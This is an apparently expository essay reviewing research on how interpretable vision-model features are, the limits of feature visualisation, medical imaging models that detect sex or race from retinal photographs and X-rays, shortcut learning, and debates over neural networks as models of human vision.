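These results don't show whether the neurons of DINOv2 or SigLIP each have one job. Cammarata's test in vision is encouraging, but it covers one family of convolutional networks, and a legible redesign doesn't show that the vision models people already use are legible. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports criticism of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it hardly more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

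Gorton's missing curves also cast doubt on the view that single neurons are always the right units to study. A curve at an angle between those of two detectors may excite both a little, and the network could use that combination even though no single neuron represents it. The two neurons detect similar curves, so the combination would not be arbitrary, but somebody who listed the neurons one at a time would still miss part of what the network can distinguish.

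The superposition experiments described earlier don't decide the matter either, because they don't show how crowded an ordinary vision model is.

### Testing features on people

A researcher who has spent months with a network may see a pattern that nobody else would. In 2021, Borowski and colleagues introduced a test of whether features make sense to other people. Participants saw images that strongly excited a unit and images that hardly excited it, then had to pick which of two new images also excited it strongly. In this test, natural images explained a unit's activity better than the best synthetic visualisations did.

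In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to 720 features from nine models. They concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. Participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

Colin and colleagues suspected that people could pass this test without understanding the feature. If all the images that don't excite a unit show corn, for example, a participant can reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit detects. To check, they replaced the strongly exciting images with ones from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

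The old scores were therefore inflated, and by different amounts for each model. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32, but it was only about 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32 was more than 26 points above its own.

### Where a feature is and what it is

In their own study, published in May 2026, Colin and colleagues removed the choice between two images. They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were general-purpose models about the same size as ViT-B.

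The researchers extracted features from each model's final representation with a sparse autoencoder. To make the features comparable across models, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad classes and selected the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of that photograph. Some features were selected for more than one photograph, so the total per model ranged from 545 to 1,305.

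Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic visualisation and nine photographs that strongly excited it, with heatmaps showing where it was active. In the "where" task, they clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. In the "what" task, they described it in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

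A click is easier to get right if a feature is active over half the picture, so the researchers adjusted the scores. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than at the clicked spot, and m the same share for the heatmap's mean value. If p is at least m, the score is

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m),

and a similar formula takes the score from 0.5 down to 0 for clicks below the mean. With m at 0.70, a click at 0.91 scores 0.85. The table multiplies these localisability scores by 100, so chance is 50.

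Descriptions received two scores. Plausibility measures how well a description matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active, as scored by CLIP. The chance level was 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Localisability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
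| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could locate features in every model much better than by chance. But all four general-purpose models scored lower than ViT-B on all three measures of interpretability, and DINOv2 was 15 points below it on localisability. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features least accurately and agreed about them least, so a researcher who judged models by how clear their features seem could easily have picked the wrong one.

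CLIP scored the descriptions but was also one of the models being compared, which might have made the comparison unfair. The researchers therefore rescored the descriptions with six other models that match images and text. Among the five models of ViT-B's size, ViT-B still ranked highest and SigLIP lowest every time.

The choice of features may have helped the models trained with labels. All the features mattered for sorting photographs into ImageNet's human-defined classes, and ViT-S and ViT-B had been trained to make that kind of distinction. Colin and colleagues give a different explanation, that general-purpose training produces features that are effective but hard for people to understand. Researchers could test between these explanations by selecting features for their importance to another task.

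The autoencoders might also affect the comparison, because they captured about 72% of the variance in ViT-B's activity but 90% in SigLIP's. If the part of ViT-B's activity they missed is harder to recognise than the rest, ViT-B's score is too high. This can't fully explain the differences between models, because the autoencoders captured almost the same share for ViT-S and ViT-B, whose localisability still differed by almost six points.

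A second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, found somewhat different features. Depending on the model, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a reasonably close match in the second set. The scores hardly changed when the researchers counted only those features, so the ranking depends less on the random start than the individual features do.

### What makes a feature easy to recognise

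Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlations for classification and for dividing images into regions ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, which is consistent with no relationship but also with a substantial trade-off.

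The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the picture. For a heatmap x with n pixels, the measure is

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1).

For a heatmap with 100 pixels, H is 0 if all are equally active and 1 if only one is active. If 25 are equally active and the rest are zero, H is (10 − 5) / 9, or about 0.56. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localisability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

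This may be because people can see where to look when the active region is small. When it is spread over a sofa, a wall and part of a cat, they have to guess what those have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on localisability.

The more closely a model's broad similarity judgements matched people's in the THINGS collection, the more recognisable its features tended to be, with correlations of about 0.85. On a second set of broad judgements, from Muttenthaler and colleagues, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant. Agreeing with people on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, did not predict how recognisable a model's features were, and neither did using the same regions of a picture as people do. A model can therefore rely on a cat's face, as a person would, but represent the face with features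 that the person can't name.

Locality and broad similarity may be correlated across these six models, so the study can't be used to determine which one helps. Training the same design with and without a reward for local features, and separately with and without human similarity judgements, would test the effect of each.

### Pictures made legible for people

Participants in these tests relied partly on synthetic visualisations. Offert and Bell, writing from the humanities in 2020, argued that such pictures are less direct evidence than they seem. They hold that a network has a "perceptual topology", a set of built-in tendencies that determine how it can represent the visual world. They use the term "perceptual bias" for the difference between how the network represents the world and how people reasonably expect it to. More varied training photographs would not remove this bias, because it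 doesn't come from the photographs alone.

Offert and Bell's argument follows the steps of feature visualisation. An unconstrained search produces static, which they take as a first glimpse of how the network represents images. Researchers then penalise fine detail to make shapes appear. These often still look like strange mixtures, because the network spreads an object over many units and reuses those units for other objects. Restricting the search to the output of an image generator gives recognisable things, but the picture can then show only what the generator can produce. Each constraint makes the picture easier to read by adding something that wasn't in the network under study. Offert and Bell conclude that feature visualisations are illustrations made for people, not records of what a network sees.

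Offert and Bell still find these visualisations useful. Their visualisation of the "fence" class in InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1, contained people. They checked the 1,300 training photographs and found that some showed people confined behind fences. The visualisation for "sunglasses" contained reflected landscapes, and the training photographs included many close-ups with scenery in the lenses. Offert and Bell had at first taken the landscapes for deserts, but that turned out to be their own interpretation.

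Experiments support the conclusion that these pictures are not records of what units respond to in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which a unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed something else, such as a doughnut. They added a small classifier to tell photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation. It let through the signal from a feather unit for photographs and from a doughnut unit for synthetic images. When they did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce almost the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

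Their next experiment used an unaltered network, InceptionV1. They visualised its output units, each of which stands for one known class, and fed the pictures back through the network. A good picture of "cat" should activate roughly the same units on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations were about as similar to those from cat photographs as the activations from photographs of flowers or aeroplanes were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

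Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what the method can guarantee. Suppose a unit's response ranges from 0 to 10, and we know the images that produce both extremes. If we guess 5 for any new image, we will be wrong by at most 5. Without strong further knowledge about the unit, no rule based on those two images can guarantee a smaller error, because units with the same extremes can respond differently to other images. The proof concerns the worst case, so visualisations may still be informative about many real units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

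These results give less support to another part of Offert and Bell's argument, that making a picture more legible takes it further from the network's own way of seeing. Geirhos and colleagues did not compare legible pictures with static, which is also far from anything the network normally processes. Gorton and Lewis, for example, found that strongly perturbed images activated unusually many features. An unconstrained search finds an extreme input, and that input may not show how the network represents a photograph of a cat any better than a legible picture does.

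Features are also harder to recognise in some networks than in others. When a network is adversarially trained, people can much more easily recognise images optimised to match its responses. Offert and Bell's other main observation, that the representation of an object is spread across many units, may also depend on the network's design, if Cammarata's retrained network is as legible as reported. Networks can have their own ways of representing images, but no single way is common to all machine vision.

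### Changing features and measuring the effect

Researchers can test a feature numerically, without judging what a visualisation of it looks like. Anthropic points out that they can record every neuron in an artificial network, silence or stimulate any of them, and see what happens. If a unit detects whiskers and the network uses it to recognise cats, silencing the unit should lower the "cat" score for photographs with visible whiskers and have little effect on the scores for photographs of cars.

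The image generators in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* allow a similar test, since a correctly named feature should change the generated picture as its name predicts. People still have to look at the picture, but they judge the feature's effect rather than an image made to activate it.

Interventions can also mislead. Changing one feature may disturb others that overlap with it. A feature found by one autoencoder may have predictable effects when turned up, even if another autoencoder would have divided the same activity differently. A successful intervention shows that a direction in the model's activity has a particular effect, but not that it is one of the model's basic parts. Pierucci and colleagues would count the measured effect as experimental identification and the word "whiskers" as a separate, semantic interpretation.

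Shone and Dunlap's work on language models suggests how to apply this to the cat-and-car unit. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron added the name "John" in two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Stimulating the cat-and-car unit on neutral images would show whether it contributes the same thing to later layers for both cats and cars, such as evidence for a V, or whether its effect depends on what else is in the picture.

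## Machines that find information people cannot see

A network's features are hard to name, and this matters in practice when the network succeeds at something experts can't do. Nobody can then check its answer by looking at the picture, or tell whether the answer depends on the patient's body, the machine that took the picture or the hospital's practices.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists can't tell from a photograph of a retina whether it is a man's or a woman's. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Most came from EyePACS, a US service that screens for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from the research project UK Biobank. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 when tested on 12,026 other UK Biobank participants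 and 999 other EyePACS patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen man's photograph gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, which would be 0.5 if the networks were guessing.

Poplin and colleagues looked for the cue by training smaller networks that also produced a heatmap of the regions they relied on. Ophthalmologists examined the heatmaps for 100 photographs without knowing what the networks had predicted. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A heatmap shows where a cue is, but not whether the network responded to the disc's size, colour or edge. The larger networks that reached 0.97 may also have used other cues.

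In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot and colleagues came close the next year in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs*, with an AUC of 0.93, but their model seemed to use a different region, the fovea. It was right about 85.4% of healthy eyes and only 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) found another pattern in diabetic patients, with heatmaps highlighting the area around the fovea in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive.

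Features that clinicians already measure contain some of the information about a person's sex. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a formula combining features such as the optic disc's shape, the paths of the vessels and the colour around the disc reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. This doesn't show that the networks use the same features.

### Teaching the cues to ophthalmologists

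Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used heatmaps and synthetic pictures only as a source of hypotheses. They trained a network to classify eyes by sex, using about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes, then altered photographs to push its output further toward "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures, the researchers derived 14 possible differences they could measure without the network, such as a larger disc or more branching vessels in men.

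Nine of the 14 differences were significant in 100 new photographs, and five of those were significant again in another 400. Men's vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper temple-side quarter of the retina. The ring around the optic disc was darker in men.

Without the second set of photographs, the researchers would have reported false cues or exaggerated real ones. Men's optic discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations in the first set but by only 0.12 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The differences that the second set confirmed were small. Men had 349 branching points on average and women 333, with a standard deviation of more than 50 within each sex.

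Delavari and colleagues then showed people pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and 31 people with no experience of such photographs 52.0%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both groups then had about 15 minutes of training, with an explanation of the cues and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues suggest that finding the cues is harder than learning to apply them.

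The AUC is equivalent to the probability of choosing correctly between a man's and a woman's photograph, so these scores are roughly comparable with the networks'. Delavari's network had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets, so people learned to do about as well as it did. Poplin's networks reached 0.97, and nobody has taught people the cues that account for the difference. All the participants received both the explanation and the practice, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

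### Recorded race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. For *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, treating race as a social category rather than a biological one. Their three main collections held about 680,000 chest X-rays. The networks had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from a different one. Networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

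Gichoya and colleagues first tested suspected cues by training models on each cue without the image:

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

Black patients have denser bones on average, so they also altered the X-rays by clipping the brightest pixels, which removes most information about bone density. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. Networks could usually predict race almost as well from one ninth of the picture as from the whole. They could still predict it after the researchers removed so much coarse detail that radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Training on images from a single machine or hospital made little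 difference.

Given these tests, no single suspected cue is likely to explain the result, but Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination might explain part of it. When they trained a network on X-rays in which diseases were equally common in each group, its AUC was 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the table suggests.

William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the settings staff use to take X-rays affect a model's predictions of race. It also found that correcting for these settings reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups than in others. This is compatible with the single-machine result, because staff can use different settings for different patients on the same machine.

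Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to put the cue into words. They trained a transformer to predict race, with about 75% accuracy, and selected the X-rays that it confidently classified as White or Asian. Their system then proposed differences between the two groups and ranked each description by

average match with group A − average match with group B.

Most of the top differences concerned procedures and general health, not anatomy. For example, X-rays in the White group more often showed an implanted port for giving drugs, while those in the Asian group more often showed normal lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely explain the prediction of race.

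That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The groups differed in these respects, but Shen and colleagues did not remove the ports from the pictures to see whether the classifier's answers changed. Their system also ranked the right description first in only 47% of test cases with a known answer. It relies on models trained to describe X-rays as radiologists do, so it would probably miss a cue that radiologists have no words for.

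### Telling a shortcut from a signal

A model that relies on a shortcut can look accurate until conditions change. Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, compared with 10 of 100 from hospital B. A model that recognised only the hospital, and answered "pneumonia" for every X-ray from A and "no pneumonia" for every X-ray from B, would be right on 80 from A and 90 from B, or 85% overall. It would do equally well on new patients from A and B, but it would have no basis for diagnosing patients at hospital C.

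*AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a 2023 review, describes models that predicted pneumonia or COVID-19 by learning where an X-ray came from. Slides published by the National Academies describe an audit in which Alex DeGrave, Joe Janizek and colleagues found COVID-19 models relying on medical devices and on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Models from six published papers, and hundreds of related models, had learned such shortcuts.

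The simplest check is to test the model on data from other hospitals. This would expose a model that recognises hospital A, but it could miss one that relies on a practice hospitals share. If staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model could succeed at a hundred hospitals by recognising which X-rays came from one.

Researchers can also test a suspected cue by removing it. If they remove it from the test images without retraining the model, a drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on it. If they also remove it from the training images, they learn whether the rest of the picture contains enough information to replace it. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on filtered X-rays and found that coarse and fine detail both contain information about race. This does not show which of them the original networks had used.

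Removing a cue can also remove useful information. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that masking the area around the lungs lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.566 on X-rays from a hospital that did not supply the training data, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. On X-rays from the hospital that did supply the training data, masking had little effect on how well the model predicted race.

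An intervention changes the suspected cue and keeps everything else the same. For a visible marker this is easy, since a researcher can paste it onto another X-ray and see whether the answer changes. For race, *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) treats an image as x = g(a, z), where a is the recorded race, z is everything else and g is the unknown process that combines them. A model f that doesn't depend on race should satisfy

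f(g(a, z)) = f(g(a′, z))

for any other race a′. Since g is unknown, researchers need an image generator to imitate it. If nobody can see the cue, nobody can check by eye that the generator changed only that.

*Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) intervenes on the representation instead. For retinal and chest images, it takes the difference between the average representations of men and women as a direction, u, scaled to length 1, and removes it from each image's representation x:

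x′ = x − (x · u)u.

It removes a direction for age in the same way. Removing any direction might make a disease classifier worse, so the researchers repeat the procedure after assigning each patient the sex and age of another patient chosen at random. Only a larger drop in performance than in this control is evidence that sex or age mattered. Even then, the classifier may have used age as a substitute for signs of disease, or ageing and the disease may change the retina in similar ways.

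### Patterns that come from the processing

A pattern can be reproducible and predictive without being a property of the patient. Buckner develops this idea in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), a response to the experiment in which networks learned real categories from photographs with apparently wrong labels. Researchers had debated whether the fragile patterns were noise or real structure in the data. Buckner suggests that some may be artefacts, systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

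The Doppler effect is one of Buckner's examples. Suppose a train sounds a 400-hertz horn while travelling at 34 metres per second, a tenth of the speed of sound. Someone by the track hears about 444 hertz as it approaches and 364 as it leaves. A naive listener concludes that the horn changed pitch, but someone who knows what causes the shift can use it to work out the train's speed.

Whether an artefact is useful also depends on the purpose. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the curve overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never eliminates it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Buckner suggests that it could help doctors time the phases of a heartbeat, but that using it to measure the heart's voltage when setting a pacemaker would be dangerous.

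In these examples, understanding an artefact means knowing which processing step produces it and under what conditions, well enough to predict when it will appear and which conclusions it supports. People can understand an artefact in this way without being able to see it. Engineers gained this understanding of the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated pictures by tracing them to the step size of one operation in the network, and could then predict and reduce them.

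The dark ring around men's optic discs is better understood than the race cue in X-rays, because Delavari and colleagues measured the ring's brightness directly from the photographs. The ring therefore can't be an artefact of the network that suggested it, though the camera could still be partly responsible for it.

Other patterns may be real but beyond human perception. Many animals have four types of colour receptor instead of our three, and Buckner points out that they can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that we can't. To tell such patterns from artefacts, Buckner recommends analysing the same data with very different methods and trusting features more if they keep appearing. This works only if the methods differ in the step that causes the artefact, and researchers may not know in advance which step that is.

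### From finding information to using it

If a model predicts sex or race well for new patients at new hospitals, the images must contain information about that trait, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will stay reliable. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the accuracy of Korot's model fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside photographs. Without knowing which cue the model uses, a clinic can't predict which new camera or disease will lower its accuracy again.

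It is also unclear whether diagnostic models use the demographic information they can detect. In a 2024 study, the models that best predicted demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups, according to an MIT news story republished by Everyday AI. The researchers suspected that these models used demographics as a shortcut.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Suppose a model gives healthy patients a score of 0.3 and sick ones 0.6 in one group, but 0.45 and 0.75 in another. It separates sick from healthy perfectly in both groups, yet a shared threshold of 0.4 would flag every healthy patient in the second group as sick. The study found gaps of this kind in chest X-ray models. Across 299 models, AUC did not differ significantly by race at either of two hospitals, but false-positive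 rates typically differed by about 0.09.

The gap was about the same whether the image encoder had learned from reports that named the patient's race or from reports without demographic terms. It appeared even when the encoder had random weights, so the encoder didn't need to learn about race to produce it. But an encoder with random weights still passes on some information about the image, so the classifier on top may have picked up a cue to race.

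Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can remove racial information from medical images, and recommend checking each model's results by race, sex and age. Even a model that passes such checks may reveal things a patient never agreed to disclose. Poplin's networks, for example, could predict with some accuracy from a photograph of the eye whether someone smoked.

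## Whether human performance and human labels are the right standard

Ophthalmologists can only guess a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, so their performance is not a useful target for a network that predicts it well. People are very good at naming objects, and for that task researchers usually use people's scores as a target for machines and people's labels to decide which answers are right. A model can beat people's score on a test even when people supplied the labels, so each standard needs its own justification.

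### What a system does and what it can do

A low score may mean that a system lacks an ability, or only that the test kept it from using the ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows two terms from linguistics to distinguish these cases. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object floating without support, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in competence. A chimpanzee may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar.

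People and networks have different limits. People have blurry peripheral vision, while many networks have to pick their answers from a fixed list. Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues gave machines a human limit by adding a blurring layer, and Zhou and Firestone gave people a machine limit by making them choose among a network's labels.

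*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) shows how much such conditions matter. The researchers used photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. CoCa, a 2022 model trained on images and text, was the most accurate network in the first two experiments.

| What people had to do | People | CoCa |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from ten categories after 200 milliseconds | 92% | About the same |
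| Choose from ten categories after 50 milliseconds | 86% | Slightly higher |
| Type any name after 50 milliseconds | 71% | 70% |
| Type any name after unlimited viewing | 94% | 70% |

CoCa chose from the same ten categories in the first two rows and from 1,000 labels in the other two. Someone could use this table to argue either that the model equals people or that it is 24 points worse. The pictures also changed between the second and third rows, and the researchers picked categories to include both easy and hard ones for convolutional networks, so none of these figures is a general score for everyday objects.

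A defender of a model could use Firestone's distinction to blame any failure on an obstacle that nobody has thought of yet. The distinction helps only when a researcher names the obstacle, removes it and checks whether the failure goes away. It matters more for a theory of human vision than for a working system. A hospital deciding who should read its scans needs to compare the model with radiologists who have their usual time and the patient's history, even if the model has neither.

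Firestone's example of a difference that remains under fair testing was judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks had done little or no better than guessing. On one problem, a million examples weren't enough for the best of them, while people needed six. Firestone rightly restricted the conclusion to networks of that kind. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on 28,000 images per problem, and it reached high accuracy on all the same-or-different problems in the set. ResNet-50 has 50 layers, while the earlier networks had at most six. It still found these problems harder than spatial ones when trained on only 1,000 images. Funke and colleagues don't count this against it, because people have had a lifetime of visual experience before they take the test.

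### A task that seemed to need human vision

Funke and colleagues also describe how they misjudged a task of their own. They drew pictures containing one main outline, made of three to nine straight lines, that was either closed or had a gap. Shorter, open pieces of line surrounded it as distractors. People are thought to tell closed outlines from open ones by joining the pieces into a whole. Since networks seem to rely on local detail, the researchers expected them to struggle.

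In a test of recognising closed outlines, ResNet-50 got 99.95% right. People, who had to say which of two pictures contained the closed outline, got 88%. To check whether the network had learned what a closed outline is, perhaps by joining up the pieces as people do, Funke and colleagues tried it on 15 variations of the pictures without further training. It could handle curved outlines and outlines with more sides. But when the lines changed colour or thickness, it did little better than guessing, whereas people scored 91% with white lines instead of black ones.

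They then trained a version of BagNet that could only use regions of 33 by 33 pixels, which are too small to show most outlines in full. It still reached close to 90% accuracy. The distractors all consisted of fairly long lines, so a short line with a loose end had to belong to an open outline. BagNet could detect such lines without a view of the whole figure, which the task had seemed to require.

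When Funke and colleagues added distractors with shorter lines, which hid the clue, BagNet failed but ResNet-50 continued to do well. ResNet-50 was evidently using something else, but the experiments didn't establish what. Its failures don't prove that it hadn't learned the concept of closure. For this task, it had been trained only on black lines of one thickness, and it may have had trouble detecting the white lines.

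In another case, the choice of pictures favoured people. Shimon Ullman and colleagues tested people to find the point at which cropping and blurring a photograph stopped most of them from recognising the object. At that point, one small cut lowered the share of people who recognised it by 0.71 on average, but lowered recognition by computer models by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the models lack. When Funke and colleagues instead searched for the crops at which the model BagNet stopped recognising the object, its recognition dropped by 0.99.

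Abrupt failure is therefore not unique to human vision, though people and BagNet depend on different fragments. The sizes of the two drops are harder to compare because the human figure is a share of people, while BagNet's is the change in one network's confidence. Networks often assign nearly 100% confidence to their answers.

The five checks in the paper's title follow from cases like these. Researchers should isolate the property they are studying, give both systems equivalent conditions, and test whether a result holds on other tasks. They should also distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary, and watch for their own tendency to assume the human solution is the only one.

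### Whether good predictions show a shared mechanism

Researchers often call neural networks the best models of human vision because the networks predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reject this inference in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin in which a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have nothing in common inside.

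They support this with simulations by Dujmović and others. The researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, whose position indicated the photograph's class, and the network learned to classify by the patch. In one version, they based the positions on recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex. If the brain responded very differently to cars and to fruit, for example, the researchers placed the patches for cars and fruit far apart. The network's table of distances between images then matched the brain's about as well as the table from a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

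Someone had to use the brain data to arrange those patches, so the simulation proves only that a high score can come from an unrelated method, not how often that happens. But ordinary photographs contain similar coincidences. Things shaped like cats nearly always have fur, so a network that detects fur could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape. This worry is more than theoretical, because Loke and colleagues found that texture features predict brain responses as well as features of whole objects do.

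Bowers and colleagues also object to how benchmarks use experimental data. Geirhos and colleagues had designed separate conditions, such as photographs and line drawings, to find out what networks rely on. Brain-Score averages over all the conditions, so its score doesn't show this. Scores can also be unstable. The same network scored 0.783 on one set of V1 recordings, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, which put it below 110th place.

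Bowers and colleagues want to judge models by experiments that change one thing at a time, rather than by average scores. A researcher might show the same objects as photographs and as line drawings, and test whether a model loses as much accuracy on the drawings as people do. If it doesn't, the result reveals something about the model's use of colour and texture, whereas a low average score doesn't show what to change. Bowers and colleagues claim that, by this standard, current networks explain almost none of the findings of psychology.

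### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries from other researchers. In one, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) agree that current networks leave many findings unexplained, but deny that this counts against neural networks in general. A large enough network can implement any mechanism, so they regard networks as a language for writing hypotheses, and think only a particular network can be wrong. They also see no need to choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments. An experiment that changes one variable can answer a precise question but may miss what makes real scenes difficult. A large set of natural photographs is more likely to include those difficulties but is less suited to answering precise questions.

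The argument about language applies to praise of neural networks as well as criticism. If neural networks can express any hypothesis, saying that they are the best models of vision means little, so the claim has to be about a particular network.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that some researchers have exaggerated, but argue that any list of failures describes networks only at one point in time. Most networks have learned to recognise still pictures, so there is no reason to expect them to reproduce findings about other kinds of seeing. Many of those findings also have no rival model that works on images. Wichmann and colleagues want models to both predict and explain, because an explanation can't be trusted if it predicts nothing, and prediction alone doesn't help anyone understand.

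Later results only partly support the snapshot argument. Networks have become better at recognising broken contours and using the arrangement of parts, but greater accuracy no longer reliably makes them more like people.

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, complain that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative and would leave the field with a separate model for each phenomenon. Bowers and colleagues do name alternatives, including Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise objects from their component parts. That theory accounts for several experimental findings, but neither it nor the network later built from it can take a photograph as input. Supporters of benchmarks think this disqualifies both. Bowers and colleagues reply that requiring models to take photographs as input rules out rival theories in advance.

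Others took more extreme positions. Op de Beeck and Bracci, in *Going after the bigger picture* (2023), think networks could provide a general framework for modelling in psychology. Moshe Gur, in a commentary printed with *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), argues that networks differ so much from the visual cortex in structure and function that they could never be models of it. *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), the response to all the commentaries, finds that researchers still disagree about what models are for.

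None of the replies answers the clock example. However, the experiments that best show how networks differ from people, such as those with metamers and rearranged tiles, are the kind Bowers and colleagues ask for, and they are possible only because researchers can show a network any picture they make. A good prediction score is a reason to run such experiments on a network, but it is a poor substitute for them.

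### Networks as another visual species

Both sides of this argument need to know which facts about human vision a model must reproduce. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, doubt that anyone knows this, but they consider crowding a clear example of such a fact. Objects rarely appear alone, so any account of human recognition has to explain why neighbouring objects make a target harder to recognise, and why adding more of them sometimes makes it easier. Many networks fail to reproduce the second effect because they pool information from nearby regions, so every extra object dilutes the information about the target. Adding a stage that separates objects from one another can solve the problem.

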